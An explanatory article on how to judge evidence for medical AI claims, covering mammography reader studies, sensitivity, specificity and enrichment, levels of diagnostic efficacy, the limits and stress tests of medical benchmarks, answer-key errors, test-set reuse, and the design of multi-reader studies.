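# Evidence standards for high-stakes AI claims: lessons from reader studies

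## Background: claims, tests and levels of evidence

A reader study tests a diagnostic tool by having several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without it. Radiologists have run such studies for decades, and regulators consider them when deciding what the maker of a diagnostic AI may claim. Other kinds of evidence range from scores on a fixed set of test cases to trials that follow patients over time. All of this evidence bears on what more people need to know when an AI matches or beats experts on a test, before they rely on it in work where errors can cause serious harm.

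For example, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares an AI with the human readers of five screening services on 115,973 cases. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the first human reader detected 7.54. The AI also marked 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the reader. That is roughly two more cancers and ten more recalls per 1,000 women, so about eight more women would have had a false alarm. Whether the additional detections justify the additional false alarms depends on factors outside the comparison, such as what the readers would do when the AI disagreed with them, and whether earlier treatment would have helped the women with the additional cancers.

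### Readers, and why they disagree

In such a study, a reader is the expert who interprets a case, and a case is one patient's images or data. More broadly, a reader can be any expert whose judgement researchers test with or without AI, and a case can be any task that the expert has to judge. In mammography, the reader looks at X-ray images of the breasts and either clears the woman until her next screening or recalls her for more tests.

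Readers looking at the same images often decide differently. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, had 28 radiologists in Spain read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with confirmed cancer. The share of women with cancer whom each radiologist recalled ranged from 63% to 97%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared ranged from 34% to 85%. Excluding the seven radiologists who did not read mammograms routinely left the first range unchanged and narrowed the second to 51–85%. Radiologists probably differ less in everyday practice, because the researchers had deliberately included a high proportion of cancers and 60 healthy women whom the screening programme had once recalled, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare.

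Readers seem to agree much more often in routine work, but mostly about women whom neither recalled. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, analysed decisions from 2012 to 2014 by pairs of readers who worked independently. The two readers agreed on 93.6% of 86,287 women at their first screening. At least one reader recalled 10,721 women, but both recalled only 5,179 of them, fewer than half.

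Radiologists disagree partly because some are more cautious than others. In the Spanish study, those who caught more cancers often also raised more false alarms. But caution cannot explain all of the disagreement. If all readers ranked the women in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, two cautious readers would mostly recall the same women. Quinn and colleagues found signs that readers with high recall rates were recalling different additional women. Practice doesn't remove the differences either. Molins and colleagues found no significant advantage for routine readers who interpreted more than 5,000 mammograms a year, though readers who learned what happened to the women they had recalled cleared healthy women more reliably.

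Some screening programmes deal with this by having two people read every mammogram. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, researchers estimated that this detects 6 to 15% more cancers. The spread among radiologists also makes "as good as a radiologist" a rather loose claim about an AI. An AI that matched the average score of the 28 radiologists in Spain would do clearly better than some of them and worse than others.

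An expert-dependent domain is a field where nobody can look up or mechanically check the right answer when making a decision, so people rely on trained judgement. Examples are medicine, law (will this clause hold up in court?), engineering (is this crack safe to leave?) and research (does this experiment support its conclusion?).

### Measuring accuracy on 100 cases

A reference standard is the procedure that establishes the right answers for scoring a reader or an AI. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, lists the usual options, including a biopsy, a follow-up examination and the judgement of reviewing clinicians. It adds that clinicians who set the answers should not also serve as readers. Reference standards also have errors. For example, if no one follows up the patients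 who first looked healthy, some of the "healthy" labels will be wrong.

Suppose 100 women have been through such a procedure, 20 with cancer and 80 without. An AI gives each woman a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and its users must choose the score at which they will recall a woman. The table shows the results of three possible choices, using invented numbers.

| Recall at a score of | Women with cancer recalled (of 20) | Healthy women recalled (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
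|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 19 | 32 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 or more | 16 | 12 | 80% | 85% |
| 8 or more | 10 | 2 | 50% | 97.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader or the AI calls positive, which is 16 of 20 at a threshold of 5. Specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative, which is 68 of 80 at the same threshold. Each row is an operating point, meaning a threshold and the sensitivity and specificity it yields. Which row is best depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy woman.

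The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for an AI that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without cancer. Connecting the three points in the table to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.89.

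An AUC summarizes an AI's performance across all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing systems. But clinicians have to act at one threshold, so the FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as well. A small change in threshold can change the result. *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a cancer that an AI marked correctly at a threshold of 2.91 but missed at 3.06. The article covers a study that compared the AI with 552 human readers on 120 examinations. Radiology Business reported that the AI reached 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity in that study, against the readers' 90% and 76%, at thresholds the researchers had chosen to match average human performance.

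Other researchers choose the threshold differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pools nine studies and reports a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. In three of them the researchers matched the threshold to a human reader's specificity, and in four they used one supplied with the product or model. In the remaining two they picked the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on the test cases themselves, which inflates both figures. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing who set the threshold and on which cases.

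The share of recalled women who have cancer also depends on how common cancer is in the group tested. With a threshold of 5 in the table, the AI recalls 28 women, of whom 16 (57%) have cancer. In a group closer to real screening, 100 of 10,000 women might have cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI would recall 80 women with cancer and 1,485 without, so only about 5% of the recalled women would have cancer. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of disease than practice does, because a test on ordinary cases would need an enormous number of them. This is called enrichment, and the FDA warns that it biases this kind of estimate.

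When prevalence is low, an AI can also be rated "no worse" than readers and still raise many more false alarms. In the breast-screening comparison of 2026, the AI's specificity counted as non-inferior if it fell short of the readers' by less than a margin of 5%. Among 1,000 women, nearly all of them healthy, a loss of five percentage points would mean almost 50 additional false alarms. The AI's actual excess was much smaller, but a screening service could not have learned that from the "non-inferior" label alone.

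A claim about accuracy needs to state its intended use: the task, user, population and setting. The FDA wants a study's cases to come from the patients the product is intended for, and its readers to resemble the clinicians who will use it. Accuracy measured with specialists reading an enriched set of films is weak evidence for a claim about general radiologists in a screening van.

### Six levels of efficacy

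A test can be accurate without benefiting patients. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, separated accuracy from benefit in a six-level scheme that people who assess medical tests still use. The right-hand column below follows the version for AI software by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*.

| Level | What researchers have to show | Typical measures for AI |
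|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The images or outputs are sound | Reproducibility, error rate |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Results separate the sick from the healthy | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC of the AI alone |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The clinician's judgement changes | Radiologists' performance with and without the AI |
| 4. Treatment | The plan for the patient changes | Effect on treatment or follow-up examinations |
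| 5. Patient outcome | The patient fares better | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Value to society | The benefit justifies the cost | Cost per year of life in good health |

The move to AI shifted the boundary between levels 2 and 3. In 1991, diagnostic accuracy already involved a person, because somebody had to read the image. Software can produce a diagnosis by itself, so Antonissen and colleagues count its standalone performance as level 2 and the performance of a radiologist using it, which a reader study measures, as level 3.

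Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. Six radiology societies illustrate this in *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare* (2020). A previously healthy 42-year-old who has had ordinary low back pain for two weeks gets an excellent MRI scan, which a highly trained radiologist interprets. The images are sharp and the reading is right, so the scan succeeds at levels 1 and 2. But such pain usually fades by itself, and the doctor would probably give the same advice whatever the scan showed. The societies suggest that this scan may do less good than an average head CT scan of a 25-year-old painter who has fallen off a ladder. The CT result can determine whether the painter needs an operation.

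Researchers do not always need evidence at every level. If an AI finds the same cancers as current readers in the same women, and doctors already know how to treat those cancers, good evidence of accuracy may be most of the evidence needed to show that patients benefit. A trial that measures patient outcomes directly can also make a separate study of doctors' thinking unnecessary. Inferring benefit from accuracy is riskier when an AI finds cancers that readers miss, because those cancers may not behave like the ones readers already find.

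Most of the published evidence is at the lower levels. Antonissen and colleagues searched for papers on 173 radiology AI products certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper, and 31% had any evidence at level 3 or above. Makers also have to produce clinical evidence for certification, so more may exist than these figures suggest, but it is not public and is therefore little help to a hospital choosing a product. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a review of tests for infectious diseases, describes a similar pattern. Studies before launch mostly cover levels 1 and 2, which may not be enough for the public and private insurers who decide whether to pay for the tests.

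### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about AI in expert work comes from treating three claims as one: that the AI is accurate on its own, that people make better decisions with it, and that using it improves outcomes. An accurate AI may not improve people's decisions, and better decisions may not improve outcomes.

An AI can be accurate on its own without helping people make better decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned some participants to consult one of three large language models (systems that converse in ordinary text) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would. When given the full scenarios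 directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, broke down the loss of accuracy by stage. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when the models received descriptions written by patients instead of doctors' complete ones, and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. The remaining drop, to 34%, occurred between the models' suggestions and people's final answers. The split is approximate because the size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. The models, GPT-4o among them, are also well behind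 those of late 2026. Newer models may draw out the missing symptoms better, which would reduce the loss during the conversation. It is less clear that a more capable model would by itself get people to pick the right suggestion from several.

Other users have done far better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students probably know which details matter and can recognise a plausible answer, while members of the public often can't. So a claim that people decide better with an AI needs to specify which people and which task, as a claim about accuracy does.

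It also needs a measure of the decisions themselves. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. With help from a language model, the workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered. They viewed the AI-assisted notes more favourably, but they got no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

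Showing that an AI improves patient outcomes takes still more evidence. In the breast-screening comparison, the result of 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women against 7.54 describes the AI alone. A woman with one of the additional cancers benefits only if a reader accepts the AI's mark and recalls her, and if treatment then helps her more than it would have after a later diagnosis.

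## Scores on fixed test sets

Standalone performance is how well an AI does on test cases with no person involved. To measure it for a mammography AI, researchers run the software on stored images and compare its output with the reference standard. For a language model, they usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MedQA, one of the best-known medical benchmarks, has multiple-choice exam questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

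Such a score supports a claim about real-world use only if several assumptions hold. The test cases must resemble those in practice, and the AI must have the information it needs. The answer key must be correct and must not have been in the model's training data. The scoring rule must penalise harmful errors more than harmless ones. A model can score highly even when some of these assumptions are false.

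### How much room the leading models have left

In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's model Darwin had answered every exam question in MedQA correctly.

Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder collections. *InclusionMed* (2026) ranks 22 models by their average on five benchmarks, which include questions from clinicians, difficult diagnoses and work in simulated patient records. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 49.1 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 48.9. The order depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 on the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, which also covers factual knowledge. On the firm's *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented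 medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 43.9%.

These scores are low partly because the InclusionMed researchers wanted hard tests. They ran eight models on eight shortlisted public benchmarks, then dropped three on which the best three models all scored at least 85 and a fourth, HealthBench, on which the models' scores barely differed. Dropping these four makes the index better at telling models apart, but it also means that a score of 49 doesn't estimate how often a model would be right in a clinic.

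Strict scoring also lowers results. PhysicianBench, one of the five benchmarks, has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total, and a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the checkpoints but only 62 of the cases. Whether 62 is a good score depends on how many cases a doctor would pass under the same rule.

### Assumptions that no benchmark can settle

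Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions behind a healthcare benchmark by the data needed to check them. Task assumptions concern the conversation itself, such as whether patients describe their symptoms the way the people who wrote the benchmark do. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the test. Outcome assumptions concern whether the user then follows the advice and whether following it helps the patient. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark can settle these, however well designed.

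The logic seems right. A model could give the same answers to the same questions in two clinics, while doctors in one follow only its good suggestions and doctors in the other follow only its bad ones. Patients would fare very differently, but any score computed from the transcripts would be the same for both clinics.

How much this matters in practice is less certain. In the experiment with members of the public, Raman and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in accuracy to outcome assumptions. But that half is what remained after they accounted for the patients' descriptions and the conversation, so it may include effects that nobody measured. The split also comes from a single experiment, and Raman and colleagues say it may not hold elsewhere.

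Not every assumption about outcomes requires a new trial. If software acts directly on the AI's output, there is no user who might ignore it. If earlier trials have shown that a treatment helps, researchers can rely on them. Researchers could also record how people respond to an AI and use the recordings to build a simulated user, which would bring some of their behaviour into a benchmark. But they would need to check the simulation against real people whenever the model or its users changed, so this would reduce the need for studies of people without removing it.

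Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers fill in a standard form. It records who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the AI's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital could then compare the completed form with its own plans. Nobody has yet shown that the form improves deployment decisions, but trying it would take little effort.

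### Complete histories and selected patients

The assumptions benchmarks make about the task often fail as well. Most benchmark cases come with the relevant facts already collected, but collecting them is a large part of a doctor's job. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells an AI that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it was the worst of her life and peaked within seconds, which are warning signs of bleeding around the brain. The AI doesn't ask about these signs and assigns her to routine follow-up.

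The paper cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations to show that this is a general problem. With complete histories, models found the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the information to 20%, models recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%. Several of the paper's authors work for the company Atman Labs. The paper's argument concerns AI that sorts patients with little or no help from a clinician, and the task is easier when a doctor takes the history before consulting the AI.

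Researchers can also raise a score by choosing which patients to include. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters where the AI's confidence exceeded a threshold. Agreement was 87.0% in the encounters excluded for low confidence. The evaluation also left out patients with several unrelated complaints or a very uncertain diagnosis. Such a result may be accurate for an AI that hands its uncertain cases to a doctor, but it would be misleading for one that has to handle every patient.

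Location and language matter too. InclusionMed identified a geographic setting for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were in the United States. About 93% of all tasks were in English.

### What happens when researchers alter the test

A stress test changes a benchmark's inputs to find out what a score depends on. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions that pair a short patient description with one or more images, taken from two medical journals. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On the *JAMA* questions, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them, so that set hardly tests whether a model can interpret images.

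The researchers then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20%. This suggests that the model had been using clues in the original options or had memorized the questions, many of which are online.

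The researchers told the models to answer only with one of the options, and guessing well from limited information isn't a fault in itself. But the scoring rule rewarded guessing. GPT-4o, an older model, mostly refused to answer without the image, which was the safer response, but scored 3.4%.

Another of their tests is more relevant to clinical use. For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, but a fall of that size suggests that the model often relied on something other than the image. Shuffling the answer options gave weaker evidence. GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly without images and 8 more correctly with them, and the researchers suggest that the gain may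 be due to chance.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stick to a correct answer when they encounter false information. To each of 10,932 medical questions, the researchers added a plausible but false statement supporting one of the wrong answers, such as an invented guideline on managing a melanoma. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. When the researchers instead added a true statement for the right answer and a false one for every wrong answer, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no additions.

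The ordinary scores revealed little about this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.5% on the original questions and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3%, but with one false statement added, Gemini abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1%. Newer models may do better. Doctors might also defer to something that looks like an official guideline, so giving them the same test would provide a useful comparison.

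Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that the official answer was still right in 84.3% of the reviews. Across all 11 configurations, the models abandoned 51.5% of their correct answers. Even if every change was reasonable in the remaining 15.7% of cases, the models would still have wrongly abandoned more than a third of their correct answers.

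Scores are lower and vary much more between tasks when the test material is realistic. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,263 tasks based on the records and examination data of heart patients at a Shanghai hospital. The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, averaged 62.55 out of 100. The models' mean score was 86.38 for compiling a patient's test reports and 17.25 for interpreting electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The researchers still excluded records with missing information, unresolved contradictions or poor images, all of which doctors have to deal with.

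CardioBench also shows how much results depend on the scoring rule. For open-ended tasks, it counted how many of the required points an answer contained and separately rated the answer's overall clinical quality. On emergency treatment, the two scores differed by about 52 points. Counting required points treats all omissions alike, so leaving out a dangerous drug interaction lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. Simple accuracy also treats all errors alike. In 100 headache cases, a model that misses five brain haemorrhages and one that orders five unnecessary scans both score 95%.

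### When the answer key is wrong

The official answers in a test set can be wrong because follow-up is missing or because a single labeller made a mistake. A panel of experts corrects some individual mistakes, but its members may all miss the same things if they see only what the AI sees.

How errors in the key affect a score depends on whether the AI makes the same errors. Suppose an AI with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 85% is tested on 1,000 women, 200 with cancer and 800 without. It finds 160 of the cancers and raises 120 false alarms. The table uses invented numbers to show what researchers would measure with different reference standards.

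| Reference standard | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 85% |
| One labeller who gets 10% of each group wrong, independently of the AI | 60% | 83% |
| A panel that sees the same images and misses 30 of the 40 cancers the AI misses | 94% | 86% |
| Biopsy or follow-up for every woman the AI recalls and one in ten of the rest, leaving out everyone else | 98% | 36% |

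In the second row, the labeller wrongly marks 80 healthy women as having cancer. The AI correctly clears most of them, but these results count as missed cancers. A flawless AI would have a measured sensitivity of only 69% against this labeller. In the third row, the AI looks better than it is because the panel's errors hide most of the AI's errors. The last row shows what the FDA calls verification bias, which arises when researchers analyse only the patients whose true condition they have established.

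Benchmarks commonly take their reference answers from experts who see the same information as the AI. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, uses the consensus of several readers as the reference standard for its benchmark of emergency abdominal CT scans. For CardioBench, 16 cardiologists wrote the reference answers and two senior colleagues reviewed them, removing anything that went beyond the information in the case. This is fair to the models, but the diagnostic score then measures agreement with cardiologists more than whether the diagnosis turned out to be right. A reference standard based on a biopsy or a later operation includes information that the AI did not have.

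Unusually low or high scores can be a sign of errors in a test's answer key. On CardioBench's ethics questions, each with five options, the models averaged 17.34%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The models may systematically disagree with the cardiologists, or the questions or marking may be flawed. Perfect scores are also suspect, because a model can only get 100% on a test with errors in its key by giving the same wrong answers.

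Using AI to mark answers complicates this further. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge open-ended tasks and noticed that some newer models knew enough to correct poor reference answers. They call this both a benefit and an issue. The marks may become more accurate, but they no longer depend only on a key that people have checked.

### Reusing test cases

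Even a sound test becomes less reliable when a developer reuses it to choose between versions of a product. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 100 cases, and each version would be right 80% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 87%. The developer could report that score in good faith, without having trained on any of the test cases, and still overstate the product's accuracy by about seven points.

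In its guidance on image-marking software, the FDA therefore discourages companies from reusing test data. For companies that still want to, it recommends drawing the cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time, using each case only a small, fixed number of times, and retiring images from outdated equipment. It also recommends logging every access to the data and keeping a firewall between the data and the algorithm's developers, who may see only summary results. The FDA wants an audit trail that includes results the company never reported to it, and separate scores for new and previously used cases. A much better score on the used cases would suggest that the developer had tuned the software to them.

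Developers of general-purpose AI work under much looser rules. Anyone can download the questions of many public benchmarks, often with the answers, and run them as often as they like. Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading developers have stopped reporting some older benchmarks. The reason is often that top models all do well on them, but a developer may also have strategic reasons. Outsiders usually can't tell which reasons apply, because there is no equivalent of the FDA's audit trail.

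Some public suites also include training material. Eight of the 30 benchmarks in Medmarks have separate training questions, which Warner and colleagues set up for developers to train models on. Training on these questions doesn't leak the test answers, but it lets a model practise on questions of the same style, so its score may improve more than its performance with patients.

Private test sets solve part of the problem. Artificial Analysis recently added a benchmark with a private test set to its general index of AI models, and the InclusionMed researchers keep their own test of 312 difficult diagnoses private. But they adapted those cases from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model may have read the originals, including the diagnoses. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking the questions and the answer key. Checking is already difficult,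 since only 104 of the 388 medical benchmarks that the InclusionMed researchers examined came with enough material to reproduce the results directly.

AI researchers do retire benchmarks, though usually for a different reason from the FDA's. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) proposes switching from an old benchmark to a newer one when the top five models' scores are less than a fifth as spread out on the old one as on the new one. For example, the top models' scores were within 1.3 points of each other on a coding benchmark but ranged over 9.1 points on a set of science questions. This rule identifies tests that no longer separate models, but it wouldn't identify a medical test that separates them well but has answers based on outdated treatment guidelines.

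### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still the obvious place to start, partly because they are cheap. InclusionMed estimates that a task cost about 6 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. Researchers can also give every model the same tasks and repeat the test when a new version comes out. Warner and colleagues compared 61 models this way, which would be too expensive with panels of doctors. Developers can repeat stress tests too, to check whether a new model has fixed an old weakness.

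Benchmarks are often better at ranking models than at predicting how well they will do in practice, because many flaws in a test affect all the models. For the ranking to be useful, the test still has to resemble the work the model will do. GPT-6 Luna came eighth of 22 in InclusionMed's reasoning tasks but twentieth in tasks that required it to carry out work, so the first result would mislead a hospital looking for software to process paperwork.

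Scores on fixed test sets are also useful for ruling systems out. A model that fails with complete information and clear questions is unlikely to succeed with less, so a low score can justify rejecting it, even though a high score could not justify deploying it. A hospital wouldn't need a reader study to decide against letting the models in CardioBench interpret electrocardiograms on their own. But it should check that the low scores weren't caused by marking errors, because Warner and colleagues found that simple marking software sometimes rejected correct answers that were in an unexpected format.

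Even a small benchmark can be enough for this. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) put 12 medical questions to six models in English and Hausa, a language widely spoken in northern Nigeria. Raters scored the answers from −1 for harmful to 2 for correct. Five small models, of a kind clinics can run offline, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

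The two raters disagreed on 22 of the 128 answers, mainly about whether a garbled reply to an emergency counts as harmful. The small models gave harmful answers in Hausa 25% or 38% of the time, depending on how the researchers resolved these disagreements. Either rate is too high for those models to give unsupervised medical advice in Hausa.

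## How a reader study is designed, and what the laboratory changes

A score on a fixed test set measures how well an AI performs alone. Researchers run a reader study, also called a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, to find out whether experts make better decisions with the AI's help.

The FDA's guidance on image-marking software describes the design of these studies step by step. Companies may use other methods, but the makers of many such products must show that the software improves readers' performance.

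*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested FxMammo, an AI that gives each mammogram a risk score and highlights suspicious areas. Seventeen radiologists at the National University Hospital in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer, first without the AI and then again with it. The design follows the FDA's advice on some points, but its departures on others affect what the results can show.

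### Choosing the readers and the cases

The AI's intended use determines who should take part in the study and which cases they should read. Goh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the AI helps less experienced radiologists, so they recruited nine junior residents, four senior residents and four consultants. None had read mammograms with an AI before. But all 17 worked at the same hospital, and the FDA warns that a small group with similar training may not represent everyone who will use the product.

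The FDA suggests drawing cases from consecutive patients who meet written criteria, excluding any whose images the developer used to build the AI. Goh and colleagues searched their hospital's archive for women aged 40 or over with the four standard views, and excluded poor images and those with implant artefacts. A biopsy had confirmed every cancer. The other women had either a benign biopsy or two years of follow-up without a cancer diagnosis. This is a strong reference standard, and it doesn't depend on the opinions of the study's readers.

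The researchers excluded a cancer if the biopsy report came more than three months after the mammogram. This made it likely that the included cancers were present at the time of the mammogram, but it also removed cancers that the hospital missed at first and found a year later. A second opinion from an AI might matter most for those cancers.

How ordinary the cases should be is a separate choice. The FDA describes three options:

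- A field test evaluates the AI in actual clinical conditions, which may take an impractical number of patients when the disease is rare.
- An enriched reader study uses stored images with a higher share of disease than practice contains.
- A stress test goes further and adds cases that clinicians find difficult, such as small polyps for an AI that detects polyps of all sizes.

Difficult cases make a study more efficient, because a cancer that every reader finds adds little information. But if the AI helps mostly with difficult cases, a stress test exaggerates its average benefit. The FDA advises against choosing cases according to how the AI performed on them. Otherwise, a company could fill the set with cancers that its product finds and radiologists miss.

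### The arithmetic of enrichment

Enrichment is hard to avoid in breast screening. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, Goh and colleagues would have needed about 42,000 unselected women to get 250 cancers. Their consultants took an average of 81 seconds per case without the AI. At that pace, reading 42,000 cases once would take each consultant more than 900 hours, compared with about 11 hours for the 500 cases in the study.

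The drawback, as the earlier example of 100 women showed, is that a positive call is much less likely to be right in practice than in the study. Suppose a reader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity whatever the mix of cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 women.

| Women with cancer | Recalled with cancer | Recalled without cancer | Share of recalled women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
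| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 99.4 | 5% |

This calculation is quicker with odds. A recall multiplies the odds of cancer by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. When half the women have cancer, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1. When 6 in 1,000 have it, the odds rise from 6:994 to 54:994, or about 1 to 18.

Results from real screening are close to the bottom row. AuntMinnie's *How well do radiologists hew to screening benchmarks?* covers an analysis of 1.6 million digital mammograms read by 359 US radiologists. Their average sensitivity was 86.9% and their average specificity was 88.9%. Of the women they recalled, 4.4% had cancer.

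Researchers can correct for enrichment by taking the prevalence from another source and recalculating. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of cases changes, which is a poor assumption for human readers.

Enrichment may also change how readers treat the AI. If the AI has 90% sensitivity and specificity, nine out of ten of its alarms are right in a set where half the women have cancer, but only about one in twenty is right in a screening service. A radiologist who learned to trust the alarms during a study could easily start ignoring them after a month of routine work. Correcting the results for prevalence can't account for this, because the reader's behaviour has changed as well as the prevalence.

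### Reading every case twice

A reader study needs a control arm to show how readers would perform without the AI. For most products, the FDA considers ordinary unaided reading the most relevant comparison. If the AI is meant to act as a second reader, the control could also be two clinicians reading the same case. Readers in both arms should work the same way, and as they would in practice.

The researchers then have to decide when the readers see the AI's output. In a sequential design, a reader judges the case alone, then immediately sees the AI's marks and may revise the answer. This suits products meant as a second look. Because the two judgements are made within minutes of each other, the reader's day-to-day variation hardly affects the comparison.

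But readers have also spent more time on the case by the second judgement, so some of the gain might have come from looking again. Readers who know that help is coming may also be less careful the first time, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. To address this, the FDA suggests withholding the AI on a random share of the cases and telling readers which ones only after they give their first answer.

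A crossover design suits an AI whose output is on the screen from the start. In the first session, each reader judges half the cases with the AI and half without. In the second session, the halves swap. If readers are more practised or more tired in one session, this affects both conditions equally and cancels out. But the design adds random variation, because the same reader may judge the same case differently on another day.

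When readers see cases again in a separate session, the FDA recommends a washout, or gap, of at least four weeks so that they forget the images. It also recommends randomising the readers, the cases and the reading conditions.

Goh and colleagues left a month between the two rounds and shuffled the cases, but every radiologist read without the AI first. The researchers cited logistical constraints for not using a crossover design. Any improvement from practice therefore counts in the AI's favour. This matters most for reading time. The average time per case fell from 70 to 50 seconds for junior residents and from 81 to 70 for consultants, but by the second round all of them had already filled in the study's form 500 times.

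Readers can speed up considerably without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports that the time per case fell by 9% to 23% during reading sessions in four studies. The consultants in Singapore sped up by 13% and the junior residents by 28%. Practice alone could plausibly explain the consultants' gain. The residents' gain is larger, but they are still learning and may benefit more from practice than consultants. A group that read the cases twice without the AI would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

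Practice and memory seem to affect accuracy less. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had five experienced readers judge the same 200 examinations twice under identical conditions. Both times, their median sensitivity was 70% and their median specificity was 82%. In a review, Boone and colleagues also found no evidence of recall bias, in which readers' memories of the cases distort the results, but they found little research on several other biases in reader studies.

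So the four-week rule seems to be a sensible precaution with little evidence behind it. The FDA accepts a shorter gap if the company can support it with data, and practice varies widely. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies of AI. Four had no washout, because readers revised their first answers with the AI's help, and four others reported no safeguard against readers remembering the cases. Most of the rest used gaps between one week and six months.

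### Deciding in advance what counts as success

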